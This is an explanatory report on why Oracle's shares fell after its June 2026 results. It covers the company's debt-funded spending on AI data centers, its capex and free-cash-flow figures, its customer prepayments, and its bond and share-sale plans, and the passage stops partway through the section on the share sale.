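# Oracle's June 2026 share price fall and the borrowing behind AI data centers

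## What does Oracle sell, and how does a company pay for data centers?

Oracle is an American technology company based in Austin, Texas. Larry Ellison founded it in June 1977, and for most of its history its main business was database software, which companies and governments use to keep their records. More recently it has built a second large business filling data centers with AI chips and renting the computing power to companies that train and run AI models. On June 10, 2026, Oracle (2026) reported record results and a plan to raise about $40 billion in the coming year, and its shares fell sharply the next day. What Oracle sells and the timing of the payments for it help explain how the shares could fall after record results.

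### From databases to rented computers

Oracle developed the first database to use SQL, now the standard language for querying databases, and has more than 400,000 customers, including Verizon, Siemens and Britain's National Health Service, according to interactive investor's *ii view*. In its traditional business, a customer buys a license, usually a perpetual one, to run Oracle's database or one of its business applications, such as accounting or payroll. The customer then pays every year for technical support and updates. Nearly all customers buy the support contract and renew it, according to Oracle's *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with US regulators. Support brought in $19.8 billion in fiscal 2026, which ran from June 2025 through May 2026, up slightly from $19.5 billion the year before. This software is expensive to write, but once it exists, Oracle can sell more licenses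 at little extra cost and without constructing more buildings.

Oracle runs the machines for its cloud services, and customers pay for access. Cloud applications are finished programs, such as an accounting system that staff open in a web browser. Cloud infrastructure is the underlying computing power, storage and networking, which customers can use to run whatever software they like. AI developers buy infrastructure, mainly time on GPUs, the type of chip most used to train and run AI models.

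The figures that Oracle published in June 2026 show how far the balance between these lines moved in one year.

| Source of revenue | Fiscal 2025 | Share | Fiscal 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | $10.2bn | 18% | $18.1bn | 27% |
| Cloud applications | $14.3bn | 25% | $15.9bn | 24% |
| Software licenses and support | $24.7bn | 43% | $24.5bn | 36% |
| Hardware | $2.9bn | 5% | $3.1bn | 5% |
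| Services | $5.2bn | 9% | $5.7bn | 8% |
| Total | $57.4bn | 100% | $67.4bn | 100% |

Cloud's total share of revenue rose from 43% to 51%, while software's fell from 43% to 36%. Software sales barely shrank in dollars, but their share fell because infrastructure grew so quickly, supplying almost $8 billion of the $10 billion increase in total revenue. *Oracle slides by most since January on mounting AI spending* (Ford and King, 2025) reported that in the quarter that ended in November 2025, infrastructure outsold cloud applications for the first time. For June to August 2026, cloud's share of revenue was up to 60%, or $11.6 billion of $19.3 billion (Oracle, 2026).

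Oracle (2025) reported in June 2025 that it had $138 billion of signed business still to deliver. Safra Catz, its chief executive at the time, thought that figure would probably more than double within a year. In September Oracle (2025) reported that it had more than tripled, to $455 billion, after the company signed four multi-billion-dollar contracts with three customers. Catz forecast that infrastructure revenue would rise from $18 billion in fiscal 2026 to $144 billion four years later. Ford and King describe a massive building program to serve OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and name TikTok and Meta as other major cloud customers. By December 2025 Oracle had more than 700 AI customers, including most of the large developers of AI models, according to CRN Asia's *Oracle Q2 earnings*.

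### From signature to payment

Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, said on the *ORCL Q2 2026 Earnings Call* in December 2025 that the company accepts an AI cloud contract only when everything it needs is in place. He listed land and power, the supply of chips and network gear, construction labor, engineers to design and run the site, the expected profit, and the capital required.

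When both sides have signed, the value of the contract enters Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO), the revenue that customers have contracted for and Oracle has not yet earned. A contract can add billions of dollars to RPO before any money changes hands. On a call in March 2025, as Oracle reported an RPO balance of $130 billion, Catz described RPO as the leading indicator of demand. She said how fast it turned into revenue would depend on the number of working data centers and the electric power available to them.

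Oracle mostly leases its data centers from outside developers, and it owes no rent until the developer hands over a finished site with its utilities. Oracle buys the servers and chips at that point or shortly before. Doug Kehring, then the principal financial officer, stressed this order on the December call, just before the shares fell 11%. He argued that Oracle can turn the cash it spends into revenue quickly because it buys the equipment "very late in the data center production cycle".

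Oracle then installs the equipment and gives the customer access. It starts recording revenue on the day the service becomes available, either spreading it over the life of the contract or recording it as the customer uses the machines. According to the Form 10-K, cloud contracts generally last one to five years, and Oracle invoices customers yearly, quarterly or monthly.

As an invented example, suppose Oracle pays $10 billion for equipment at the start of a five-year contract. The customer pays $4 billion a year, and rent, power and staff cost Oracle $1 billion a year. By the end of the first year, Oracle has spent $7 billion more than it has received. It recovers its spending early in the fourth year and finishes the fifth $5 billion ahead, before interest. The contract is good for Oracle, but someone has to provide the $10 billion at the start.

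Growth makes the shortage worse. If Oracle starts a second contract twice the size of the first in the second year, and a third contract four times the size of the first in the third year, the yearly shortfall grows from $7 billion to $11 billion and then to $19 billion. Each contract eventually makes money, but the company runs further short of cash as long as each year's purchases outgrow the fees from earlier ones.

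Kehring's point about timing is therefore correct but limited. Buying late shortens the wait for the first payment, and leasing spares Oracle the cost of construction, but Oracle still pays for a chip at once and collects the fees for its use over years. Oracle warns in its Form 10-K that the wait can lengthen if a critical component arrives late, and that it may then have to pay the running costs of a site that earns nothing yet. It also says that its data center leases typically do not match customers' contracts in length or price, so Oracle may still owe rent after the fees have stopped.

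Oracle can have customers or suppliers cover the upfront cost of chips. Under a prepayment contract, the customer pays in advance and Oracle uses the cash to buy the chips for that contract. With bring-your-own hardware, the customer buys the chips, and Oracle houses and runs them. Oracle (2026) said in March 2026 that most of the growth in its RPO that quarter came from these two kinds of contract. Chip suppliers may also lease their products to Oracle instead of selling them. Magouyrk told analysts that having Oracle buy everything itself is "obviously the most cash intensive upfront" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Oracle expects to increase OCI margins by 30-40%*).

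### Measuring the gap

Three figures from a company's accounts show how large the gap is. Operating cash flow is the cash that the ordinary business brings in from customers over a period, minus what it pays for wages, rent, power, interest and taxes. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets, which at Oracle means mostly servers, chips and other data center equipment. Free cash flow is operating cash flow minus capital expenditure. A company can use positive free cash flow to pay dividends, repay debt or save, but has to cover negative free cash flow from savings, borrowing or new shares.

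Fiscal 2025, the last year before the giant contracts, makes a convenient example because the two sides almost cancel out. The Form 10-K gives the sum in millions of dollars:

20,821 (operating cash flow) − 21,215 (capex) = −394 (free cash flow)

Oracle's ordinary business brought in $20.8 billion in cash, about $0.4 billion less than the $21.2 billion the company spent on equipment. Oracle also paid $4.7 billion in dividends. Its cash balance still stayed close to $10.5 billion because it borrowed about $5.6 billion more than it repaid.

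Yet Oracle made a net profit of $12.4 billion in the same year. The difference lies mostly in how accountants treat equipment. They spread the price of a server over the years they expect it to be useful, instead of deducting it all from profit when the company buys it, and call each year's portion depreciation. In fiscal 2025 Oracle deducted $3.9 billion of depreciation from its profit but spent $21.2 billion in cash on new assets. Free cash flow shows how much money the company must find this year, while profit is the better guide to whether a contract pays over its whole life, provided the equipment lasts as long as the accountants assume.

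The shortfall was also new. In the twelve months to August 2024, Oracle had free cash flow of $11.3 billion. Over the next three quarters, its twelve-month operating cash flow rose from $19.1 billion to $20.8 billion, while its twelve-month capex rose from $7.9 billion to $21.2 billion. In June 2025, management expected capex of more than $25 billion in fiscal 2026, according to Oracle's *ORCL Q4 2025 Earnings Call*. Capex that year was $55.7 billion, while operating cash flow grew to $32.0 billion, leaving free cash flow at minus $23.7 billion.

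### Bonds, ratings and new shares

Companies that need this much outside money usually begin with bonds. A bond is a loan that the company divides into tradable pieces and sells to investors such as pension funds and insurers. It has a face value, which the company repays on a fixed date, and a coupon, the yearly interest as a percentage of face value. Oracle sold many bonds in fiscal 2026, including $3.0 billion with a 4.80% coupon, due in September 2032. It must pay their holders $144 million in interest every year until then and repay the $3.0 billion at the end, regardless of what its data centers earn.

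Investors judge the risk of such a loan partly by its credit rating, a specialist agency's grade of how likely the borrower is to pay in full and on time. Grades of BBB- or Baa3 and better (the agencies use different scales) count as investment grade, and many bond funds are allowed to hold little else. Anything lower is called high yield, or junk. On the December 2025 call, Kehring described keeping an investment-grade rating as a "foundational principle". The rating affects the interest Oracle must pay on new bonds. Oracle warns in its Form 10-K that a downgrade could also raise the interest on some existing debt, make short-term borrowing harder, affect the terms on which it can lease data centers, and require it to post more collateral.

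A company can also sell new shares. It never has to repay that money and owes no interest on it, but the existing owners end up with a smaller part of the company, which investors call dilution. Shareholders tend to dislike share sales for this reason, although lenders find them the most reassuring way for a company to raise money. Oracle had about 2.88 billion shares in June 2026. If it sold 100 million more, somebody who owned 1% of the company would own 0.97%, and profit per share would drop by about 3% until the new money earned something.

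### Why the largest cloud companies could start with their own cash

Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet are hyperscalers, companies that run cloud data centers on the largest scale. Like Oracle, they must buy chips before they can rent them out. But when the AI boom began, they had far more cash coming in from existing businesses: online retail at Amazon, software subscriptions at Microsoft and advertising at Alphabet. Their clouds were also older and larger than Oracle's, so fees from data centers they had already built helped pay for new ones.

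The Stack wrote in December 2025 that the hyperscalers had paid for their data center hardware largely with their own cash, while Oracle had borrowed to keep up. In *Oracle blows investors away with 22% ‘hyper growth’* (Gerut, 2026), Melissa Otto, head of research at S&P Global Visible Alpha, similarly said that the hyperscalers' balance sheets and cash positions were "very good with the exception of Oracle".

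At the end of May 2025, before the largest contracts arrived, Oracle already owed about $92.6 billion in bonds and other borrowings and held only $11.2 billion in cash and securities. It had just spent all of its operating cash flow, which was large for a software company, on equipment. Oracle could have built more slowly, and in December 2025 Kehring said it would expand further only where the profit was sufficient and capital was available on good terms. But by then it had promised customers several hundred billion dollars' worth of computing, which it could not supply at the pace its own cash allowed. In fiscal 2026 its capex was 83% of its revenue. Cancelling the whole dividend, $5.8 billion that year, would have closed about a quarter of the gap.

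## What did Oracle report, and how far did its shares fall?

Oracle published its results for the fourth quarter of fiscal 2026, the three months to May 31, after the stock market closed on Wednesday, June 10. Investors usually judge results against the average forecast of the analysts who follow a company. Data firms such as LSEG, Zacks and Visible Alpha each collect forecasts from a slightly different group of analysts, so news outlets can cite slightly different averages for the same company.

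Oracle reported record revenue of $19.2 billion for the quarter and $67.4 billion for the year, only slightly more than analysts had expected. Two days before the report, *Oracle 2026 revenue seen rising 17% on Cloud surge* (Kamboj, 2026) gave Visible Alpha's average estimates as $19.1 billion and $67.3 billion.

### The quarter against the forecasts

The cloud, software and margin forecasts in this table come from investingLive (2026), and the others come from Reuters' *Oracle's AI spending blows past estimates, raising worries over growing debt*.

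| | Reported | Forecast | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $19.18bn | $19.10bn | +21% |
| Cloud infrastructure revenue | $5.79bn | $5.72bn | +93% |
| All cloud revenue | $9.91bn | $10.00bn | +47% |
| Software revenue | $6.82bn | $6.88bn | −2% |
| Adjusted operating margin | 45% | 43.5% | up from 44% |
| Adjusted earnings per share, without one-time gains | $2.03 | $1.96 | +20% |
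| RPO | $638bn | $593bn | +363% |

Cloud infrastructure accounted for about $2.8 billion of the $3.3 billion increase in Oracle's quarterly revenue. Cloud infrastructure revenue nearly doubled in a year but was still much smaller than that of the market leader, Amazon, whose cloud business took in $37.59 billion in the March quarter, according to *Oracle beats on earnings, but stock drops*.

Total cloud revenue fell slightly short of forecasts because of the applications business. Cloud applications revenue grew 10% to $4.1 billion, but analysts' forecasts for infrastructure and total cloud revenue imply that they expected nearly $4.3 billion. The biggest surprise was RPO, which grew by $85 billion in three months, about twice the increase analysts had forecast.

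Operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs, before interest and tax. Oracle's margin held up even though the cost of providing cloud services and software support rose 56%, to $5.2 billion. The company spent 10% less on sales and marketing than a year earlier and 2% less on research and development. Interest, which operating margin excludes, rose 47%, to $1.4 billion for the quarter.

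### Why there were two earnings figures

Oracle earned $1.45 a share in the quarter under standard US accounting rules (GAAP). Like many technology companies, it also publishes an adjusted figure, which analysts use for their forecasts. This figure excludes three costs: the shares Oracle gives employees as pay ($1.2 billion in the quarter), restructuring ($0.8 billion), and the gradual write-down of intangible assets such as acquired technology ($0.4 billion). Excluding them added $1.9 billion after tax, or 66 cents a share, bringing adjusted earnings to $2.11 a share.

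The $2.11 still included one-time gains on investments. Oracle said in a footnote that adjusted earnings were $2.03 a share without them. The 8-cent difference is a little over $230 million.

News outlets differed in which of the two figures they used. WTOP's *Oracle* (2026) compared $2.11 with a Zacks forecast of $1.96 and described the $2.11 as adjusted for one-time gains and costs, although it still included the investment gains. Reuters compared $2.03 with LSEG's forecast, also $1.96. Reuters' comparison is fairer, because a windfall from an investment is a poor measure of how well Oracle's business is doing. By that comparison, Oracle beat the forecast by 7 cents rather than 15.

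The gains made a bigger difference over the full year. They came from Oracle's sale of its Ampere chip business and its warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) in Bloom Energy, a fuel cell maker. Adjusted earnings for fiscal 2026 were $7.63 a share with the gains and $6.83 without them, a difference of about $2.3 billion in total. Without the gains, earnings per share would have grown 13%, more slowly than revenue, instead of 27%.

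### Cash flow and the forecast for fiscal 2027

Most of the year's $23.7 billion shortfall in free cash flow arose before the final quarter. Axios' *Oracle's data center spending worries investors* reported that the shortfall from March to May was $1.87 billion, even though Oracle spent $16.5 billion on capital expenditure, more than analysts had expected. Operating cash flow in those three months must therefore have been about $14.6 billion, almost half of the year's total.

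Oracle also gave guidance (its public forecast of its own results) for fiscal 2027. It confirmed an earlier forecast of $90 billion in revenue, 34% more than in fiscal 2026, and raised its forecast for adjusted earnings to $8.05 a share. Oracle described that as 18% growth from the $6.83 that excludes the investment gains, but growth from the reported $7.63 would be less than 6%.

Oracle forecast revenue growth of 27% to 29% and adjusted earnings of $1.72 to $1.76 a share for the first quarter, June to August 2026. Analysts had expected revenue growth of about 28%, in line with the forecast, and earnings of $1.68 a share, slightly below it. If revenue grew 28% in the first quarter, growth would have to speed up to about 35% over the other three quarters to reach the full-year target of $90 billion. In September Oracle changed its full-year guidance slightly, to at least $90 billion of revenue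 and earnings of $8.10 a share.

None of these figures was a serious disappointment by itself. But in the same release Oracle announced its plan to raise about $40 billion, and on a call that evening it forecast more capital spending for fiscal 2027 than analysts had expected.

### The share price on June 10 and 11

Oracle's shares closed at $201.26 on June 10, before the results came out. Shares in large US companies also trade electronically in the evening and early morning, but with fewer buyers and sellers, so prices can swing widely. Reuters reported a fall of 8.9% and Axios one of about 11% at different moments that evening.

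The next morning, Oracle's shares were at $186.70 before the market opened, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oracle slides as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors*. They fell further once regular trading began. *Stock Market Update* (2026) recorded $178.02 an hour into the session, and MarketBeat (2026) gave the day's low as $175.28.

| New York time | Price | Change from June 10 close |
|---|---|---|
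| June 10, close | $201.26 | |
| June 11, before the open | $186.70 | −7.2% |
| June 11, 10:30 a.m. | $178.02 | −11.6% |
| June 11, day's low | $175.28 | −12.9% |
| June 11, close | about $184 | −8.5% |

Oracle's shares fell 8.5% that day, according to two reports written after the close, Newsday (2026) and The Standard's *Wall Street indexes jump Trump says strikes against Iran canceled*. Reuters' *Oracle shares slide as hefty AI spending, debt plans spook investors*, published while the market was still open, reported a 12% fall.

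By the close, the shares had recovered about a third of their loss at the day's low. News about Iran probably helped. Around midday, President Donald Trump called off a threatened attack on the country, and US stocks jumped. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, ended the day up 1.8%, and the Nasdaq composite, which is weighted more toward technology, rose 2.5%.

Estimates of the money lost also depend on the time of day. BNN Bloomberg's figure of more than $40 billion was based on the price before the open, while Reuters' figure of $72 billion was based on the fall of about 12% during the session. Reuters put Oracle's market value, the total value of its shares, at $578.83 billion before the fall. Afterward it was $529 billion, according to Trefis' *5-Day Sell-Off Sends Oracle Stock Down -22%* (2026), so the loss at the close was about $50 billion.

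### How the fall compares with Oracle's other bad days

During trading on June 11, Reuters noted that Oracle's drop would be its largest in one day since January 2025 if it lasted. The drop narrowed to 8.5% by the close, which was smaller than the fall on Friday, June 5. The shares fell about 9.6% to $213.68 that day, according to Miami Herald's *Oracle suffers its roughest session in months ahead of earnings*.

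There were larger falls before that. The shares dropped 11% on December 11, 2025, after an earlier increase in planned spending. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the biggest drop since January 27, 2025, so the January fall was larger. In September 2023 the shares lost 13% in a day after a weak forecast, their worst day in 21 years according to TradingView's *ORCL*. At least four days in less than three years were therefore worse than June 11 in percentage terms. But the 2023 fall wiped out a little over $40 billion, less than the 8.5% fall in 2026, because Oracle had become a much more valuable company by then.

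Compared with the rest of the market, Oracle's shares did worse on June 11 than on June 5. On June 5 investors were selling technology shares generally, after a disappointing forecast from the chip designer Broadcom and a strong jobs report that made higher interest rates more likely. The Nasdaq fell 4.2% that day, and Oracle did about 5 percentage points worse. On June 11 Oracle did 11 points worse than the index, because its shares fell while most others rose.

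Trefis calculated that Oracle's shares lost 22% during a losing streak of five trading days, from June 5 to June 11, and that its market value fell by about $150 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that loss came before Oracle published its results.

### Other technology shares

Some European software and technology companies fell with Oracle on June 11. SAP, a German company that competes with Oracle in business software, was down 4.4% in early trading, and Capgemini, a French technology consultancy, was down 3.6%. By the close, SAP had lost 6.6%, Capgemini 4.2%, and Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of design software, 5.8%, according to Business Recorder. European exchanges close before noon in New York, so these shares had finished trading before Trump's announcement lifted the US market.

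European technology shares were already under pressure from a downgrade when Oracle's fall added to it, according to Reuters. UBS Global Wealth Management had just lowered its rating of the sector from "attractive" to "neutral", partly because it considered the shares expensive, the Star-Telegram reported. It is not possible to tell from the closing prices how much of SAP's loss came from the downgrade and how much from Oracle.

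Shares in companies that make AI chips and chip-manufacturing equipment rose on the day Oracle's fell, despite both pieces of news. In the United States, an index of semiconductor companies rose 7.9%, its best day since April 2025. In Europe, two Dutch makers of chip-manufacturing equipment, BE Semiconductor and ASM International, gained 6.6% and 7.3%, while the broad STOXX 600 index of European companies rose 0.5%.

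## How much does Oracle plan to spend, and why are there two figures?

On the evening of June 10, Oracle's new chief financial officer, Hilary Maxson, told analysts the company expected to spend about $70 billion on data center equipment in fiscal 2027. Many news reports put the figure at up to $95 billion, which is also correct. Oracle expects its reported capex, the amount that will appear in its cash flow statement, to be between $90 billion and $95 billion. The $70 billion is its "net cash outlay for capital expenditures", a measure Oracle introduced that day. It leaves out equipment that customers pay for in advance and some short-term finance from manufacturers.

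Reported capex would rise 62% to 71% from $55.7 billion in fiscal 2026, and the net cash outlay would rise about 47%.

### An ambiguous sentence on the call

Maxson had joined Oracle two months earlier from Schneider Electric, a French electrical equipment maker, and this was her first earnings call. According to Moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*, a machine-generated transcript, she said in her prepared remarks that the figure of about $70 billion "includes" customer prepayments and timing effects of $20 billion to $25 billion, "so our reported CapEx will be higher by this amount". This is inconsistent, because if the $70 billion already included the prepayments and timing effects, Oracle's own share would be only $45 billion to $50 billion and there would be no reason for reported capex to be higher. MarketBeat (2026) repeated the wording in its summary of the call.

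In the last question, Kirk Materne, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked Maxson to clarify. She answered that reported capex is the $70 billion plus the $20 billion to $25 billion. An edited transcript, Dolphin Research's *Oracle (Trans): 2027 capex exceeds 90bn, with one-quarter covered by prepayments* (2026), records the same answer. She added that the timing effects concerned only the outside manufacturers that build Oracle's equipment and were not vendor financing, in which a supplier lends its customer the money to buy its products.

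Sources also differ on when customers would pay. Reuters wrote that Oracle expected customers to repay it for the $20 billion to $25 billion, and that Maxson had not said how soon. Moomoo's transcript of her answer also has "repayments", but Dolphin Research's has "prepayments". "Prepayments" must be right, because Maxson went on to say that Oracle collects this money upfront.

### Which figure to compare with analysts' forecasts

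Reuters, using LSEG data, reported an average forecast of $67.66 billion for Oracle's fiscal 2027 capex. *Oracle's AI investments spook investors despite impressive earnings and revenue beats* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) gave an average of $71.77 billion and compared it with the $70 billion figure, which makes Oracle's plan look slightly smaller than expected. *Oracle spending plans make investors nervous* (Bowman, 2026) cited a similar forecast of nearly $72 billion but compared it with the figure of up to $95 billion, which is about a third higher.

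Bowman compared Oracle's planned capex with analysts' capex forecasts. The net measure did not yet exist when analysts made those forecasts, before June 10. Oracle's $90 billion to $95 billion was 33% to 40% above the LSEG average. Some analysts may have left out equipment that customers would pay for, since Oracle had said in March that it did not expect to raise extra money for most of its newest AI contracts. Oracle's figure would have surprised those analysts less.

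The $70 billion figure is the better starting point for estimating how much money Oracle must raise or earn. Using the full $95 billion would overstate that amount by more than a third.

### How Oracle gets from one figure to the other

The table shows the full calculation for the last two fiscal years, from Oracle's June results, next to the forecast for fiscal 2027.

| | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 forecast |
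|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capex | $21,215m | $55,663m | $90bn–$95bn |
| Minus short-term manufacturing finance | $1,422m | $3,345m | $20bn–$25bn for both deductions |
| Minus customer prepayments | none | $4,592m | |
| Net cash outlay | $19,793m | $47,726m | about $70bn |

The first deduction comes from how Oracle obtains its servers. Outside manufacturers build most of its cloud equipment, and in some cases Oracle buys the components itself and supplies them to the manufacturer. Oracle records part of the cash that then passes between the two companies as short-term financing. In fiscal 2026 it received $3.3 billion more from manufacturers in this way than it paid them. This delays Oracle's payments but does not reduce them, and if the flow reversed in a later year, the net cash outlay would be higher than reported capex, other things being equal.

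The second deduction is cash from customers. Oracle's *Organization and Significant Accounting Policies*, a note to its annual accounts, reports $4.6 billion of it in fiscal 2026 and none in the two years before. The quarterly figures show all of it arrived between March and May 2026. Because these customers pay long before they receive the service, accounting rules treat the payment partly as a loan to Oracle. Oracle records interest on it, generally at about the rate it would pay to borrow elsewhere, although the amount was too small to matter in fiscal 2026.

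Maxson gave a single range covering both deductions in fiscal 2027. Prepayments probably make up most of it, since Oracle received $11.4 billion of them in the first quarter alone, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026).

Bring-your-own hardware appears in neither figure, because Oracle never buys it. Suppose two customers each need $5 billion of chips, and one prepays Oracle for them while the other buys them directly. Oracle reports $5 billion of capex for the first contract and none for the second, although it spends none of its own money on the chips in either case. Reported capex can therefore change with how contracts are structured, which is a good reason to publish a net figure. Oracle said prepaid and bring-your-own hardware together came to $75 billion across its large AI contracts.

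### Prepayments also raise operating cash flow

Oracle's operating cash flow of $32.0 billion for the year already includes the prepayments from customers. The net cash outlay of $47.7 billion is also lower because of them. Subtracting this outlay from operating cash flow therefore counts the prepayments twice and understates Oracle's shortfall, at $15.7 billion. A proper comparison would also take the prepayments out of operating cash flow.

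| Fiscal 2026 | Standard calculation | Prepayments removed from both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $31,977m | $27,385m |
| Spending on equipment | $55,663m | $47,726m |
| Shortfall | $23,686m | $20,341m |

The shortfall shrinks from $23.7 billion to $20.3 billion. The difference is the $3.3 billion of short-term manufacturing finance. Removing the prepayments lowers each line by $4.6 billion, so the gap between them doesn't change.

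Prepayments still help Oracle. In the invented five-year contract from earlier, the equipment costs $10 billion and the customer pays fees of $4 billion a year. If the customer instead pays $10 billion at the start and $2 billion a year afterward, Oracle still finishes $5 billion ahead, before interest, but doesn't have to come up with the first $10 billion itself. Free cash flow as normally calculated already includes this benefit, and the new measure does not add to it.

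The $4.6 billion of prepayments raised the growth in Oracle's operating cash flow in fiscal 2026 from 32% to 54%, the figure in its results announcement. They had an even larger effect in the last quarter, when they made up nearly a third of the roughly $14.6 billion of operating cash flow. Oracle's shortfall in those three months was only $1.87 billion, in large part because customers had paid early for computing they had not yet received.

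### Why spending in fiscal 2026 passed $50 billion

Oracle had already raised its spending forecast for fiscal 2026 from more than $25 billion to $35 billion in September 2025 and then, as Fortune reported, to about $50 billion in December. Kehring defended the December increase by saying that "the vast majority" of the spending was on "revenue-generating equipment" for the data centers, according to CIO Dive.

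The final figure was $5.7 billion higher still. Oracle had spent about $39 billion by the end of February, which left nearly $11 billion of its forecast for the last quarter, but it spent $16.5 billion. The year's net cash outlay of $47.7 billion does not show that Oracle kept to its $50 billion forecast, because the December forecast was for capex before any deductions.

On the June call, an analyst from Guggenheim Securities asked whether rising component prices, especially for memory chips, had caused the increase. Magouyrk said it was "not due to component prices from our perspective" and attributed it largely to timing. He said part of his job was to find ways to spend the money sooner so that revenue could start sooner. CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* reported that he had blamed higher component costs as well as faster spending, but both transcripts of the call contradict this. The prepayments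 received in the same quarter may also have allowed Oracle to buy some chips earlier than it had planned in December.

Buying equipment early may explain why Oracle missed its target in May, but it should also leave Oracle less to buy in fiscal 2027. Oracle's forecast for that year was also well above what analysts expected, so timing does not explain why the building program as a whole was larger than they had thought.

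Magouyrk did not deny that memory and storage had become more expensive, but he said Oracle tries to pass the increase on to customers. Oracle offers a fixed price when it knows its costs, either because the equipment is already running or because it has locked in prices for space, power, staff and components. When delivery is too far off or supply too uncertain, the contract lets the price move with Oracle's costs.

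Floating-price contracts protect Oracle's profit better than its cash. If memory prices rise before Oracle buys the servers, it has to pay the higher price at once, unless the customer has prepaid, and it recovers the difference through higher fees over several years. Capex can therefore rise with component prices even when the profit margin doesn't fall. In its Form 10-K, Oracle (2026) was less certain than Magouyrk about the margin. It warned that higher supply chain and energy costs could reduce the margin of its cloud and software business, depending partly on whether it could pass them on to customers.

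### What the money buys

In fiscal 2026, the book value of Oracle's property and equipment (the purchase price minus depreciation so far) rose from $43.5 billion to $100.0 billion.

Companies usually measure an AI data center's capacity by the electric power it can use. One gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Oracle delivered more than 1.2 gigawatts to customers in fiscal 2026, and Magouyrk expected it to deliver nearly another gigawatt between June and August 2026.

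He also reported on Oracle's five largest sites. The best known, in Abilene, Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a data center project of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank. Stargate has nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity in four states and a projected cost of more than $400 billion, according to The Next Web's *Oracle spent $55.7 billion on data centres in a single year*.

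| Site | Contract signed | Customers start using it | Progress reported on June 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | not given | already in use | 42% of capacity delivered; another 35% due within 90 days and the rest in the following quarter |
| Shackelford County, Texas | August 2025 | first half of 2027 | 115 megawatts of power available, more than a month early |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | September 2025 | first half of 2027 | Power to come from Bloom Energy fuel cells |
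| Saline, Michigan | October 2025 | second half of 2027 | Core of the network ahead of schedule, due by the end of 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | September 2025 | second half of 2027 | No separate milestone given |

Morningstar's *After Earnings, Is Oracle Stock a Buy, a Sell, or Fairly Valued?* judged that Oracle's biggest projects were on or ahead of schedule. The evidence came from Oracle and was still thin for the four newer sites. Early power in Texas and an early network core in Michigan were encouraging, but neither site had yet delivered computing to a customer. Morningstar also wrote that Oracle's data centers generally begin service within 18 months of the contract, but by Oracle's own dates, the Michigan and Wisconsin sites will take at least 21 months.

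These dates also affect when the spending brings in revenue. Fiscal 2027 ends in May 2027, before the Michigan and Wisconsin sites open and perhaps only weeks or months after the New Mexico and Shackelford County sites do. Oracle buys equipment late in construction, but some of what it buys in fiscal 2027 will still earn little or nothing until fiscal 2028.

Morningstar estimated that the $90 billion to $95 billion would bring nearly 3 gigawatts of new capacity into use, at a little over $30 billion per gigawatt. Dividing fiscal 2026's capex by the 1.2 gigawatts delivered gives about $46 billion per gigawatt. The difference does not show that building has become cheaper, because each year's spending includes equipment that goes into service the following year, and customers can supply some of the chips.

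Oracle said in its Form 10-K that it expected capex to keep rising in fiscal 2027 and beyond, although it could delay some of the spending if necessary. Morningstar forecast that the total would pass $100 billion by fiscal 2028 and reach $150 billion by fiscal 2030.

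## Where will the money come from, and how much does Oracle owe?

Oracle planned to spend a net $70 billion or so in cash on equipment in fiscal 2027, more than double its operating cash flow of $32.0 billion in fiscal 2026. In its June results announcement, Oracle (2026) said it expected to raise about $40 billion in debt and equity in fiscal 2027. It had raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion of equity in fiscal 2026.

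### What was new in the June plan

Half of the $40 billion in Oracle's June plan was first announced in February 2026, when the company said it would raise up to $50 billion. Within days it sold $25 billion of bonds and $5 billion of preferred stock that will later convert into ordinary shares. The other $20 billion was to come from an at-the-market offering, in which a company gradually sells new shares at the market price. Oracle had sold none of these shares by May 31, and it included the full $20 billion in the June plan.

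That left about $20 billion of new fundraising, and Oracle did not say how it would divide this between debt and shares. It did say that it "does not expect to issue additional debt in calendar year 2026." Oracle would therefore have to issue any new bonds between January and May 2027, and depend on its savings and share sales until then.

Maxson's version on the call was looser. According to Moomoo's transcript, she expected no additional debt in calendar 2026 "beyond what is already included in our fiscal year 2027 guidance". That guidance included the $40 billion of debt and equity, so by her wording Oracle could have sold some of the bonds before the end of December. The written announcement is probably the better guide, because it is close to what Oracle said in March, when it repeated that it expected to issue no bonds in 2026 beyond February's plan. Both versions were forecasts that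 did not bind the company.

### Bonds and bank loans

Most of the money in fiscal 2026 came from bonds. Oracle sold $18 billion of them in September 2025 and $25 billion in February 2026. It said orders for the February sale were a record and well above the amount on offer, but it had to pay higher interest rates than in September, according to the coupons listed in its Form 10-K.

| Approximate life of the bond | Coupon, September 2025 | Coupon, February 2026 | Increase, percentage points |
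|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4.45% | 4.95% | 0.50 |
| 7 years | 4.80% | 5.35% | 0.55 |
| 10 years | 5.20% | 5.70% | 0.50 |
| 20 years | 5.875% | 6.55% | 0.675 |
| 30 years | 5.95% | 6.70% | 0.75 |
| 40 years | 6.10% | 6.85% | 0.75 |

A coupon depends on general interest rates as well as the borrower's own risk, so Oracle's finances may not explain the whole increase. Interest on the $43 billion comes to about $2.4 billion a year, but the accounts for fiscal 2026 include only part of a year's interest on each batch.

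Oracle also has a $5.1 billion bank loan due in August 2027, which it has the right to extend. It can sell up to $10 billion of commercial paper, unsecured notes that companies typically repay within months, and had $1.5 billion outstanding at the end of May. In March 2026 it replaced a $6 billion bank credit line with a $10 billion one, which it had not used by May 31. Oracle can borrow, repay and borrow again under the new line until March 2031, as long as its earnings before interest, tax and depreciation stay at least three times its net interest cost. By a simple calculation from its accounts, those earnings were nearly eight times net interest cost in fiscal 2026.

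### The share sale

Under the at-the-market program, Oracle tells a group of banks how many new shares to sell and when. It doesn't have to sell any and can stop if the price falls, so the $20 billion is less certain than money from a completed bond sale. Oracle warned in its Form 10-K that it might not complete the program, and that the expectation of new shares could itself push the price down.

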